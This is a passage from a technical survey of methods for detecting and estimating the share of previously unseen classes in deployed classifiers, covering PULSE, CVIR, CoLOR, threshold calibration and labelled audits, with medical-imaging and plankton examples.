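CVIR was the most accurate in every row, although its lead over nnPU ranged from 0.2 to 5.1 percentage points. The comparison gives an advantage to uPU and the discriminator, because Garg and colleagues again used labelled new cases to decide when to stop training them. (TED)ⁿ, which has to estimate the share during training, stayed within three points of CVIR throughout.

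The theory behind CVIR is narrower than these results. In 2022, Garg and colleagues proved that CVIR finds the best classifier for a linear model with unlimited data, when the known and new classes don't overlap. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on the older uPU and nnPU losses. It proposes another non-negative loss for classes of unequal size and for known cases in the unlabelled sample that are hard to tell from the rest. Unequal classes are normal when a new disease first appears, but the 2021 comparison did not cover them.

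### Combining the two classifiers in PULSE

With several known classes, the monitor also has to decide which known class a case belongs to. PULSE splits the decision in two. The discriminator, trained with CVIR, gives d(x), the probability that the case is known. The source classifier gives f_j(x), its probability for known class j, which needs correcting for label shift. The combined probabilities are

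- known class j: d(x) × w(j) f_j(x) / Σ w(l) f_l(x)
- new class: 1 − d(x)

The sum runs over the known classes. The weight w(j) is class j's share of the target cases that belong to known classes, divided by its share of the source data. In the running example, PULSE estimated relative shares of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each class made up half of the source data, so the weights are 1.2 and 0.8.

Suppose a patient's probability of being a known case is 0.3, and the source classifier gives 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Applying the weights gives 1.08 and 0.08, which rescale to 0.931 and 0.069. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.279 for A and 0.021 for B, which leaves 0.70 for the new disease.

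This rule is exact if d(x) is a true probability for the target data and the source classifier is calibrated. The first condition depends on how the monitor trained the discriminator. (TED)ⁿ leaves out the known-share and new-share weights in CVIR because early, inaccurate estimates of the share made the classifier worse. The discriminator's output then suits data with equal numbers of known and new cases. If the known share is 0.80, the odds of being known should be four times as high. A score of 0.3 then becomes a probability of 0.63, and the patient above most probably has A. Garg and colleagues note that such weights matter little for deep networks when the classes are well separated, but the weights can still reverse the diagnosis for a patient with an intermediate score.

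Picking the most probable label can also label a case "new" when it is probably known. If a case has a 60% chance of being known, spread evenly over ten known classes, each known class gets 6% and the new class gets 40%, so the case is labelled "new". The rule minimises the number of wrong labels, but a monitor who only wants to know whether a case is new should compare d(x) with 0.5, or with a threshold that reflects how serious each kind of mistake is.

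### Finding new cases at the expense of known ones

The alternative, solving one PU problem per class, is to train a separate classifier for each known class and label a case "new" if all of them reject it. This favours the new class, and the table shows by how much in the 2022 experiments. For each method, it gives the percentage of known cases labelled correctly and the percentage of new cases found. DANCE and the backpropagation method are the open-set domain adaptation methods mentioned earlier.

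| Method | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, new | CIFAR-100, known | CIFAR-100, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem per class | 79.4% | 98.9% | 22.6% | 99.1% |
| PULSE | 91.8% | 88.4% | 67.2% | 63.5% |
| Backpropagation | 66.2% | 42.0% | 17.7% | 81.6% |
| DANCE | 85.5% | 14.5% | 66.4% | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the one-problem-per-class method found 99.1% of new cases but classified only 22.6% of known ones correctly, probably because it labels a case "new" when it is unsure which known class the case belongs to. Suppose a patient certainly has one of three known diseases, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each disease's classifier gives a probability below 0.5, so all three reject the patient and the method assigns the label "new". Such uncertainty is more common with the 85 known classes in CIFAR-100 than with the nine in CIFAR-10. PULSE avoids the problem because its discriminator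 estimates only whether the patient has any known disease.

The published figures are not fully consistent. For the one-problem-per-class method on CIFAR-100, the two rates of 99.1% and 22.6% imply an overall accuracy of about 45% when the new class's share is 0.298, but the same table gives 36.3%. The gap between the two rates is too wide for this discrepancy to change the conclusion, but small differences between methods are less reliable.

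### Why a fixed threshold does not carry over

DANCE and similar methods label a case "new" when the classifier's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Garg and colleagues suggest that the fixed threshold is one reason these methods perform poorly, because a threshold that suits one share of new cases may not suit another.

Whether a detector that flags 5% of known cases and 60% of new ones reduces errors depends on the new class's share. With a new share of 0.20, 75% of flagged cases are new, and the detector misclassifies 12% of the target data, compared with 20% if it flagged nothing. With a new share of 0.01, only 11% of flagged cases are new, and the detector misclassifies 5.35% of the data, compared with 1% if it flagged nothing. To minimise errors, the monitor should flag a case only if its score is at least (known share)/(new share) times as common among new cases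 as among known ones. That ratio is 4 when the new share is 0.20 and 99 when it is 0.01.

### Choosing a threshold for a wanted detection rate

Someone monitoring a classifier may care more about finding new cases than about the total number of errors. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) describe a system that identifies insects in freshwater samples. They want it to raise an alarm for, for example, 95% of insects from unfamiliar species, and a scientist examines each alarm. Setting a detection rate requires knowing how new cases score, but their scores are available only mixed with those of known cases.

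The method recovers those scores with the same subtraction as EULAC. For a threshold t on an anomaly score, let K(t) be the fraction of known cases that score at or below t, and T(t) the same fraction for target cases. The fraction of new cases that the threshold misses is then

missed(t) = (T(t) − known share × K(t)) / new share

The monitor calculates the missed fraction using each score in the two samples as the threshold, then picks the highest threshold that keeps this fraction within the chosen limit. Higher thresholds produce fewer false alarms, so this choice produces the fewest that the limit allows.

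Suppose the new class makes up 0.20 of the target data, and 42% of target cases and 50% of known cases score below some threshold. The fraction of new cases missed is (0.42 − 0.80 × 0.50)/0.20 = 0.10, so the threshold flags 90% of new cases, along with half of the known ones. Among 1,000 target cases, that would be 180 new and 400 known cases, so fewer than a third of the flagged cases would be new. The method can meet any detection rate even with a poor detector, but a poor detector produces more false alarms.

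Liu and colleagues' formula for the sample size that guarantees 95% confidence that the detection rate is at most five percentage points below the chosen one requires about 71,000 cases in each sample when the new share is 0.20. It requires about 35 million when the new share is 0.01, because dividing by a small share magnifies every sampling error in T and K.

Much smaller samples often suffice. In simulations with nine measurements per case and a target detection rate of 98%, the method found 97.7% of new cases on average when the new class made up 20% of cases and each sample had 10,000 cases. When the new class made up 1%, the method found 93.2% with samples of 10,000 and only 71.0% with samples of 100. The threshold therefore tends to be too high when samples are small.

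False alarms varied far more on real data. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues repeated the experiments and replaced the 2018 figures. With a target detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate on six tabular datasets ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, depending on the dataset and the new class's share.

### What a wrong share does to the threshold

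If the estimate of the new class's share is too low, the method subtracts too many known cases from the low scores and sets the threshold too high. The next table continues the example, where the true share is 0.20, using three values for the new share and a 10% limit on missed cases.

| New share used | Known below threshold | Target below threshold | Estimated missed | Actually missed | Known cases flagged |
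|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.420 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.252 | 10% | 6% | 70% |

Using a new share of 0.16 instead of 0.20 doubles the number of missed patients, while the method still reports that it misses 10%. The detector also looks better because it raises fewer false alarms. A larger error could be noticed, as before, because it would imply a detection rate above 100%. With a new share of 0.10, the missed fraction at the middle threshold would be (0.42 − 0.90 × 0.50)/0.10 = −0.30, which means a detection rate of 130%. But 0.16 is the smallest new share that fits the scores in this example, so the scores can't rule it out.

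The estimates from BBE, DEDPUL and the kernel methods tend towards this smallest share. When new cases resemble known ones, a monitor who uses these estimates in the threshold formula will therefore miss more new cases than intended. The 2022 paper tests several estimators of the smallest share for this purpose and describes the results as usable in practice.

Overstating the new class's share is safer than understating it. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection guarantee still holds if the monitor uses an upper limit on the share, provided that low scores are at least as common among known cases as in the target data. But in the 2022 experiments, overstating the share by no more than 0.01 raised the detection rate by at most 0.047 and the false-alarm rate by up to 0.246. Neither version of the paper tested understated shares. The upper limit has to come from outside the unlabelled data,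 and Liu and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge, earlier data or inspection of a sample of target cases.

Under label shift, K must also be corrected to describe the known cases in the target data rather than those in the source data. Suppose 60% of A cases and 40% of B cases score below the threshold. In the source data, where the classes are equally common, K is 0.50. Among known target cases, 62.5% of which are A, it is 0.525. If the threshold misses 10% of new cases, T is 0.80 × 0.525 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.44. Using the source value of K would give an estimated missed fraction of 20%, and the monitor would lower the threshold unnecessarily. If B had grown instead of A, the estimate would be too low and the monitor would miss new cases. Reweighting the source cases by PULSE's relative shares before calculating K removes the error to the extent that those shares are right.

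A fixed threshold keeps the same detection rate when the new class's share rises or falls, because that rate depends only on how new cases score. The proportion of alarms that are correct does change with the share. The detection rate holds only while later new cases resemble those in the target sample, so a second new disease that appears after the monitor sets the threshold could go undetected, however carefully the monitor chose it for the first.

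## When the known classes also change in appearance

The methods described so far assume that known classes look the same in deployment as in training, but often they don't. A hospital may buy a new scanner, start serving another town, or see fewer severe cases because patients come in earlier. Each of these events alters p(x|y), so it counts as background shift, as label shift does.

### How a change of subtypes inflates the new share

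A class often contains unlabelled subtypes. Suppose half of the class A patients in the source data have severe disease, and their scans look unlike any others. In deployment, only 40% of A patients are severe, while A, B and the new class have their usual shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and do not overlap. At best, PULSE would resample the source data until A and B had the right proportions, 0.625 and 0.375. Severe A cases would then make up 0.3125 of the source data but only 0.20 of the target data, a target-to-source ratio of 0.64. No other inputs have a lower ratio, so an estimator that finds the minimum would estimate the new class's share as 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 instead of 0.20.

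The same pooling error occurs here within a class. Resampling corrects the proportions of A and B because the source cases are labeled by class. Severity is not labeled, so the monitor cannot correct the proportion of severe cases within A. If the hospital records severity, or which scanner took each image, the monitor can treat each combination of class and recorded attribute as a separate known class and estimate its share like any other.

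Any change in the mix makes some subtype rarer, so with unlimited data and no overlap, the estimated new share is always too large. If the subtype that shrinks most falls to a fraction f of its former frequency within the known cases, the estimate is 1 − (1 − r)f, where r is the true new share. In the example, f is 0.8. A hospital with no new disease would then get an estimate of 0.20, and one with a new share of 0.01 would get 0.208. If half of all patients had the new disease, the estimate would be 0.60, a much smaller relative error. The smallest new share that fits the data is no longer a safe lower limit either, because calculating it assumes that the known classes have not changed.

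A new scanner can cause larger errors than a change of subtypes. If its images have a grain that never occurs in the source data, it is impossible to tell from unlabelled images alone whether an unfamiliar scan comes from a new disease or from the new machine. Suppose the machine scans 30% of known patients, and these scans make up 24% of the target data. A method that counted every unfamiliar image as a new case would report a new share of at least 0.24, and 0.44 if it also found all of the real new cases.

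### Why strong positivity is no longer enough

Strong positivity requires each known class to have some inputs that occur in no other class. This is enough to determine the class shares under label shift, but not under background shift. The proof by Chaudhari and colleagues uses two known classes and four possible inputs, shown here with one choice of numbers.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
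|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the source data | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B in the source data | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Target data | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pattern 1 occurs only in A and pattern 2 only in B, so strong positivity holds. The target data could arise because all known patients now show pattern 3 and the new disease causes pattern 4, or because all known patients show pattern 4 and the new disease causes pattern 3. Both situations produce the same source and target data, but a classifier that is perfect in one is wrong about every case in the other. Any algorithm the monitor uses must therefore have an expected error of at least 50% in one of them.

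The new share is 0.50 in both of these explanations. In a third, there is no new disease and the known patients are split evenly between patterns 3 and 4, so the data do not determine the share either. The example is extreme because both known diseases have lost their usual presentation. It shows that no guarantee can cover every background shift, but it does not show that mild shifts cause much harm.

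Chaudhari and colleagues therefore rely on two other conditions:

- Separability: the new class never produces an input that occurs in the source data.
- Support overlap: every known case in the target data has an input that can occur in the source data, however rarely.

As under label shift, the new share is then the fraction of target cases outside the region covered by the source data, however much the known classes have changed within that region. The paper defines separability more loosely, as the existence of a classifier that makes no mistakes between new and known cases in the target data. The four-pattern example also meets that definition, so the guarantee needs the stricter version above. Support overlap fails if target images come from a scanner whose grain does not appear in the source data.

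With unlimited data, an ideal domain discriminator would find the right region, because only new cases would have a predicted probability of 1 of being from the target data. But a known subtype that is 19 times as common in the target data as in the source data would have a probability of 0.95, and a network trained on a few thousand cases may not reliably distinguish 0.95 from 1.

### Limiting false alarms on source data

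Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, use a rule that handles such subtypes better. They choose a detector that flags as many target cases as possible while flagging at most a small fraction β of source cases. Blanchard and colleagues had studied similar rules for known classes that do not change.

In the example with severe A cases, suppose β is 1% and the detector compares the target with the original source data, half A and half B. It can flag the whole new class, 20% of the target data, without flagging any source case. It can then also flag inputs that make up 1% of the source data. The best choice is mild A scans, which rise from 25% of the source data to 30% of the target data, so flagging them adds 1.2 percentage points. The detector flags 21.2% of the target data, much closer to the true new share than the 36% from the lowest ratio. The fall in severe cases does no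 harm, because a detector that flagged all of them would flag 25% of the source data, well above the 1% limit.

The rule works only if events that are rare in the source data remain fairly rare among known cases in deployment. Wald and Saria measure this with a divergence between the source distribution P and the distribution Q of known cases in the target data:

d = largest value of 2 × |P(g) − Q(g)| over all detectors g with P(g) ≤ β

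P(g) and Q(g) are the fractions of cases that detector g flags under each distribution. Common subtypes can change a lot without affecting d. But if 1% of known patients in the source data show an unusual reaction to a drug, and 20% do after the hospital changes its treatment, then d is at least 0.38. A detector could flag all of these patients and stay within its limit. If it also flags every case of the new class, and that class makes up 20% of the target data, it flags 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 36% of the target data.

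The guarantee applies to fairly simple models. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that it depends on a measure of the model's flexibility and no longer applies to neural networks that can fit their training data perfectly. *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem in graphs, where each case is a node connected to other cases and the mix of subgroups changes.

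### CoLOR

CoLOR, short for Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition, applies the same rule to large networks and classifies the known cases at the same time. Chaudhari and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Split the source and target data into training and validation parts.
2. Build one network whose shared layers feed several outputs, or heads. One set of outputs names the known class. Each of ten further heads is a detector of new cases, with its own candidate for the new share: 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.45.
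3. Train all the heads together. The first set learns from the source labels. Each detector tries to flag as few source cases as possible while flagging at least its candidate share of the target data.
4. On the validation data, measure what fraction of source cases and of target cases each detector flags. Discard any detector that flags 1% of source cases or more.
5. Of the remaining detectors, keep the one that flags the most target cases.

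Step 3 swaps the goal and the limit, which made training more stable. It also creates the need for a grid, because nobody knows in advance what fraction of the target data to flag. Training cannot enforce the candidate share exactly, so CoLOR adds a penalty for missing it and adjusts the weight of that penalty as training goes on. Putting all ten detectors on one network means training it once instead of ten times. (One of the paper's formulas reverses the inequality in step 3, so that a detector could satisfy it by flagging nothing.)

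In the running example, a detector set to flag 20% of the target data can do so without any false alarms. A detector set to flag 25% must also flag known cases equal to 5% of the target data. Even if these were all mild A scans, it would flag about 4% of the source data (0.05/1.2), and step 4 would discard it. Step 5 would then keep the detector set to flag 20%.

### What the theorem covers

To explain why limiting false alarms might help large networks, Chaudhari and colleagues analyse linear classifiers with one known class. Each input has more features than there are training cases, so a classifier can fit every case perfectly. Known cases centre on μ in the source data and on −μ in the target data. New cases centre on −η, where η is perpendicular to μ. Both classes have normally distributed noise, but known cases don't vary along η and new cases don't vary along μ. The length of μ measures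 the size of the background shift, and the length of η measures how distinctive the new class is.

The analysis compares two rules. Each picks the shortest weight vector w that meets its constraints:

- Domain discriminator: w·x ≤ −1 for every source case and w·x ≥ 1 for every target case.
- Simplified CoLOR: w·x ≤ 0 for every source case and w·x ≥ 1 for every target case.

Under the theorem's conditions, with high probability, the discriminator separates new from known target cases with an AUC below 0.5, while simplified CoLOR has an AUC above 0.9. The discriminator fails because nearly all target cases are known ones that have moved from μ to −μ. It can separate those from the source cases by their position along μ, and it fits the few new cases by memorising their noise. New cases outside the training data lie near zero along μ, so they score lower than known target cases when they should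 score higher.

The conditions are narrow. Write |μ| and |η| for the two lengths, N for the number of target cases and M for the number of those that are new. The theorem requires, among other things:

- |η| ≥ 16/√N
- |μ| ≤ ½√(N − M)
- |η|/|μ| ≤ 1/(8(1 + √(NM)))

The second and third conditions together force |η| below 1/(16√M). The first condition can then hold only if M/N is below 1/65,536, so the theorem covers only new classes that make up less than about 0.0015% of the target data. Both rules also put every target case, including known cases, on the "new" side, so the result applies only to the order of the scores, not to the grid, the choice of detector or the estimate of the new share.

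A simulation with a new-class share of 0.15 suggests that CoLOR's advantage over the discriminator extends beyond these conditions. CoLOR's AUC was 0.94 and the discriminator's was 0.51. When Chaudhari and colleagues made the new class less distinctive by reducing the length of η from 1.0 to 0.4, CoLOR's AUC fell to 0.81. At a length of 0.2, it was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

### Experiments on scenes, animals and reviews

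The main experiments use three public datasets, with the background shift created on purpose:

- SUN397 contains photographs of places. The known classes are indoor categories such as shops and workplaces, and the mix of subtypes, such as bakeries and banquet halls, differs between source and target. The new class is one of three groups of natural outdoor scenes.
- CIFAR-100 provides four known classes (aquatic mammals, flowers, fishes and birds), again with a changing mix of subtypes. The new class is babies, men, butterflies, rockets or streetcars.
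- Amazon Reviews contains product reviews in six categories. Each category in turn is the new class, and the balance of positive and negative reviews changes in the others.

The new class's average share was 0.07 on SUN397, 0.07 on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on Amazon Reviews. The paper's dataset overview swaps the CIFAR-100 and Amazon Reviews figures, but its detailed results list shares from 0.07 to 0.32 for the six review categories, with an average of 0.16.

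The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the fraction of cases flagged as new that really are, and the area averages it over all detection rates. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the new class's share of the data. "Backpropagation" is the method by Saito and colleagues.

| Method | SUN397, no shift | SUN397, shift | CIFAR-100, no shift | CIFAR-100, shift | Amazon, shift |
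|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| uPU | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Backpropagation | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

(For SUN397 without the shift, the paper's main text gives 1.00 for uPU and 0.24 for backpropagation. Those figures match its results for a different network, so the table uses the detailed results for the same network.)

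SUN397 gives the clearest evidence that background shift does harm. The discriminator ranked new cases perfectly without the shift, so CoLOR could not improve on it. When the background shifted, the discriminator's score fell to 0.54, while CoLOR's fell only to 0.91. The discriminator's AUC fell much less than its score, from 1.00 to 0.91. When only 7% of cases are new, even a small fraction of known cases ranked highly can outnumber them, which lowers precision far more than AUC.

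Gains were smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, CoLOR and the discriminator tied without the shift, and CoLOR led by 0.09 with it. CoLOR's score rose from 0.29 to 0.33 with the shift, but the new class's share was also higher in those runs, so the rise does not mean that the shift helped. On Amazon Reviews, CoLOR had the best score in 21 of 30 runs, but its average was only 0.03 above uPU's. That dataset has no comparison without the shift.

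PULSE scored 0.20 on SUN397 even without background shift, when its assumption about the known classes held, so we can learn little from the comparison about how much background shift harms it. A plain discriminator scored 1.00 on the same data, and PULSE also uses a discriminator to find new cases, so its low score is probably due to the small share of new cases or the settings that Chaudhari and colleagues chose for it.

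Better features reduced the effect of the shift. The SUN397 figures in the table come from a ResNet trained on ImageNet. With CLIP features, the scores under background shift were 0.95 for CoLOR, 0.87 for the discriminator and 0.60 for PULSE, so CoLOR's lead over the discriminator shrank from 0.37 to 0.08. Training the detectors together with the known-class outputs also mattered less. It raised the score from 0.80 to 0.91 with the ResNet, but with CLIP features the detectors did slightly better alone (0.97 versus 0.95).

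On CIFAR-100, ZOC, a detector not included in the table, had the highest score under the shift, 0.74. ZOC uses CLIP and trains on neither the source nor the target data. CLIP's own training data, a huge collection of captioned images, may well have included babies and streetcars, so this score doesn't show how ZOC would handle a truly new class. On SUN397, ZOC scored only 0.23.

CoLOR also improved accuracy on the known classes in SUN397. With the ResNet, it classified 83% of known target cases correctly, compared with 72% for an ordinary classifier trained only on source data and 85% for CAC, a method that groups each class around a fixed point. On CIFAR-100, however, CoLOR scored slightly lower than PULSE (0.59 versus 0.62) on a measure that combines known-class accuracy with detection. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest adding methods that adapt a network during deployment.

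The experiments test one kind of background shift, in which familiar subtypes become more or less common. They don't test data from a new scanner or a second hospital, although differences between hospitals are part of the paper's motivation. To check separability, Chaudhari and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled new cases, which someone monitoring a deployed model would not have, and looked for scores above 0.98. Amazon Reviews scored below that, so the result there shows that CoLOR tolerates some overlap.

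CoLOR's developers also designed the shifts, tuned the competing methods and ran the comparison. The earlier paper by Wald and Saria and the one by Chung and colleagues both share authors with the CoLOR paper, so neither is independent confirmation. CoLOR's code is public, so a hospital could test the method on its own records before relying on it.

### Small new shares and the fraction flagged

CoLOR's advantage depends on the size of the new class. When Chaudhari and colleagues varied the new class's share on SUN397 under background shift, CoLOR was clearly ahead below 0.2, and the other methods caught up quickly above 0.3. Below 0.01, all the baselines failed. The theorem applies only to linear classifiers and to shares far below 0.01, so it does not cover this range.

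A detector that ranks new cases well also may not flag a fraction close to the new share. For one group of outdoor scenes, the paper reports five runs in which the true new share was about 0.06. The detectors that CoLOR selected flagged 0.18, 0.12, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.18 of the target data, an average of 0.14, which is more than twice the true share. In the two runs that flagged 0.18, the detector must have flagged at least about 13% of the known target cases, despite its limit of 1% on source data. The background shift had made inputs that were rare in the source data much more common, which is what the divergence in Wald and Saria measures.

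The candidate shares also did not control how much of the target data the detectors flagged. In one run, the detector for a candidate share of 0.02 flagged 18% of the target data, while the detector for 0.45 flagged 4%. The selected detectors still ranked cases well, with areas under the precision-recall curve of at least 0.85. On this evidence, CoLOR is better suited to choosing which patients a doctor should examine first than to estimating how many have the new disease.

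The range of candidates still matters. For the same group of scenes, a grid from 0.20 to 0.45 reduced the precision-recall area from 0.93 to 0.59, probably because every candidate was far above the true share. For the other two groups, the same change reduced it by at most 0.09. The paper also reports results for a grid of only very small candidates, but all twelve figures are identical to those from a separate test of how many candidates to use, so one set may be a copying error.

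Chaudhari and colleagues recommend choosing the grid by simulation. The monitor withholds a known class from training, adds its cases to the unlabelled data at several shares, and finds the smallest share at which CoLOR still detects them. A hospital that did this with one of its known diseases would learn roughly how common a similar new disease must become before CoLOR can detect it. A new disease that looked more like the remaining classes would have to be more common.

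## Checking the estimate with a labelled sample and repeating it over time

Every estimate from unlabelled data depends on an assumption about the unlabelled class. Experts can avoid that assumption by labelling a random sample of target cases. If doctors review 400 randomly chosen patients and find 80 with a disease outside the classifier's list, the estimated new share is 0.20, with a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80/400) = 0.02. This works even if the new disease closely resembles the known ones or the known ones have changed in appearance. The doctors don't need a name for the new disease, but they must be able to tell that it is none of the known ones.

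The number of labels needed for a 95% margin of d around a share r is

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/d²

Estimating a share of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 456 labels, and halving the margin takes four times as many. Liu and colleagues can get an interval without target labels, but only by assuming a formula for the class densities.

A labelled random sample with no cases from the new class still puts an upper limit on that class's share. If the share is r, the chance that n random cases include none from the new class is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 300 labels with no new case give a 95% upper limit of about 1%. Blanchard and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot give a useful upper limit.

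Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 80% of new cases but also call 2% of known cases new, a true share of 5% would appear as 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 2% = 5.9%. With no new class at all, they would still report 2%. When the new class is rare, false positives can therefore distort the estimate more than missed cases do, so a second opinion on every case marked "new" is worthwhile. *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening* describes a suitable procedure for 5,918 eye images. Two retina specialists labelled each image independently, a third settled disagreements, and signs of disease that fitted none of the listed conditions went under "Other".

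### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately

When the new class is rare, most cases in a random sample belong to known classes. To find more new cases, reviewers can use a detector to sort the data into groups and label more from the groups likely to contain them. This doesn't bias the estimate if they label a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size.

In this example, a detector flags 10% of the target data, and reviewers label 200 flagged and 300 unflagged cases.

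| | Share of target data | Labelled | New | Rate | Contribution to new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.10 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Unflagged | 0.90 | 300 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1 | 500 | 123 | | 0.069 |

The standard error is

√(0.10² × 0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.90² × 0.01 × 0.99/300) = 0.006

With 500 labels drawn at random from the whole target sample, it would be 0.011. Matching the precision of the stratified design would take about 1,660 random labels. The raw fraction of new cases among the labels, 123/500, is not a useful estimate of the new class's share, because the reviewers deliberately sampled more heavily where new cases were common.

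If the reviewers labelled only flagged cases, they would find the 0.060 those cases contribute but could not tell how much the unflagged cases add. If 15 of the 300 unflagged cases had been new instead of three, the total would have been 0.105, with no change in the flagged cases. The unflagged group also accounts for about two thirds of the variance, because each label there represents many more target cases. Three new cases are too few for the standard error to be exact. The 95% interval for the unflagged rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so that group could contribute between 0.002 and 0.026 to the total.

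The audit also measures the detection rate, which source data can't provide. The detector caught 0.060 of the 0.069 that were new cases, or 87%, and flagged 0.040 of the 0.931 that were known, or 4.3%. If it flags 14% of the target data the following month, the estimated share of the new class is (0.14 − 0.043)/(0.87 − 0.043) = 0.117, with no new labels needed. Ye and colleagues made the same correction with a reference sample, but here the detection rate comes from the actual new class. The correction is valid only while both rates stay the same.

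### Unseen classes in eye clinics and plankton counts

Das, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *AI in the Shadows*, compared retinal screening software with a full examination by an ophthalmologist in 98 cancer patients in New Delhi. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration and glaucoma. It reported diabetic retinopathy in ten patients, but only two had it. The other eight had leukaemic retinopathy, which causes similar bleeding in the retina and for which the software has no label. Five patients had optic atrophy, which the software also has no label for, and it did not flag the atrophy in any of them. Reviewing only the flagged patients would have uncovered the leukaemic cases but probably missed the optic atrophy.

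The ophthalmologist also found lesions at the edge of the retina, outside the camera's view. Reviewers who had only the software's images would have missed them, so a labelled sample is most useful when reviewers have more information than the classifier. The study is small and from a single centre, and unusual eye disease is far more common in cancer patients than in ordinary screening patients, so its rates don't apply to other clinics.

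Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, studied a more typical group, 1,051 consecutive diabetes patients at an Italian hospital. One ophthalmologist graded every patient's images without seeing the software's output. The software flagged 271 patients, 161 of whom had no diabetic retinopathy. The ophthalmologist reported some other finding in 80 of the 161, including 35 with a problem of the retina or optic disc that might itself need a specialist. At least 3.3% of all patients therefore had such a problem. The total is unknown because the paper tabulates other findings only for flagged patients. If 5% of the 705 unflagged patients without retinopathy also had such a problem, the count would double.

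The Italian study also illustrates two difficulties with audits. First, the people audited may differ from the population of interest. The study found no severe retinopathy among the 1,051 patients and gives an upper limit of 0.35%. (The limit is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because the interval is two-sided.) But patients already diagnosed with retinopathy never entered the screening programme, so the limit doesn't apply to diabetes patients in general. Second, unlabelled cases are often not a random subset. Another 33 examinations lacked a complete report, and the software had flagged 18 (55%) of them, compared with 26% of the rest. If all 15 unflagged patients without a complete report had needed referral, the software would have detected 62.5% of the patients needing referral, not the reported 100%.

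The same problem arises on a larger scale in plankton surveys, where ecologists want to know how common each species group (taxon) is. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three image collections and withheld some taxa and debris from training. They then drew artificial communities of 500 images and compared the estimated shares with the true ones. In the controlled tests, unseen classes made up as much as 40% of the images. Their error measure is half the sum of the absolute errors in share over all known taxa and one "unknown" group, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong).

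For 22,753 Baltic zooplankton images from *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skytta and colleagues, 2025), the error depended heavily on the threshold for calling an image unknown. A threshold chosen to catch 95% of unknown images gave an error of 0.695, nearly all of it from known plankton that the classifier had called unknown. A threshold chosen to keep 95% of known images gave 0.135. The threshold that minimised the error on labelled validation communities gave 0.118. Tuning the threshold this way made almost no difference on one of the other two collections.

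These figures come from counting labels after applying a threshold, without correcting for the detector's error rates. A specialist could match the average error of 0.118 by correctly labelling about 115 random images, assuming ten taxa and an unknown group, all equally common. Fewer images would be enough if some taxa dominated. The imaging instrument in *Quantification in-the-wild* (2015) takes about 100,000 pictures a day, so the specialist would label roughly one in 900 of a day's images. The sample would still give little information about taxa with a share below 1%.

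Other benchmarks leave out the rare or unknown classes that matter here. The plankton benchmark in *Quantification in-the-wild* drops every class with 1,000 images or fewer. The test set of a 2019 skin-lesion challenge did include categories absent from the training data, and *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of those images as malignant. A later evaluation on the same test set, *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, removed the unknown category and kept 6,191 of 8,238 images, so its results exclude a quarter of the test set.

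### When the labelled and unlabelled estimates disagree

If the reviewers are reliable and the sample is random, the labelled estimate should take precedence, because averaging it with the unlabelled estimate would keep part of the latter's bias. The monitor should first check that the gap between the two estimates exceeds sampling error, and then use the direction of the gap to look for the cause.

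An unlabelled estimate that is too low suggests that some new cases look known. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases in each sample, BBE gave a new share of 0.126 when the true share was 0.20. If the 400 random labels give 0.20, the gap is more than three standard errors. BBE relied on the target cases above its threshold being known. If the labelled estimate is right, new cases make up 1 − 0.80/0.874, or about 8%, of the cases above that threshold. Reviewers can test this by labelling 100 of them. Finding about eight new cases would confirm that overlap caused the gap. If they find none, the gap has another cause, perhaps that reviewers are calling unusual known cases new.

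An unlabelled estimate higher than the labelled one suggests background shift. In the previous section, a fall in severe disease among class A patients, from 50% to 40%, raised the estimated share of the new class from 0.20 to 0.36. The 400 labels would include about 200 patients with A, of whom about 80 would have severe disease. The source data would predict 100, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Reviewers should therefore record severity, scanner and similar details along with the class. The gap could also arise because reviewers are mistaking the new disease for a known one, which a further test or a second specialist might reveal.

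Agreement rules out only large failures. With a standard error of 0.02, the audit would usually miss a bias of 0.03.

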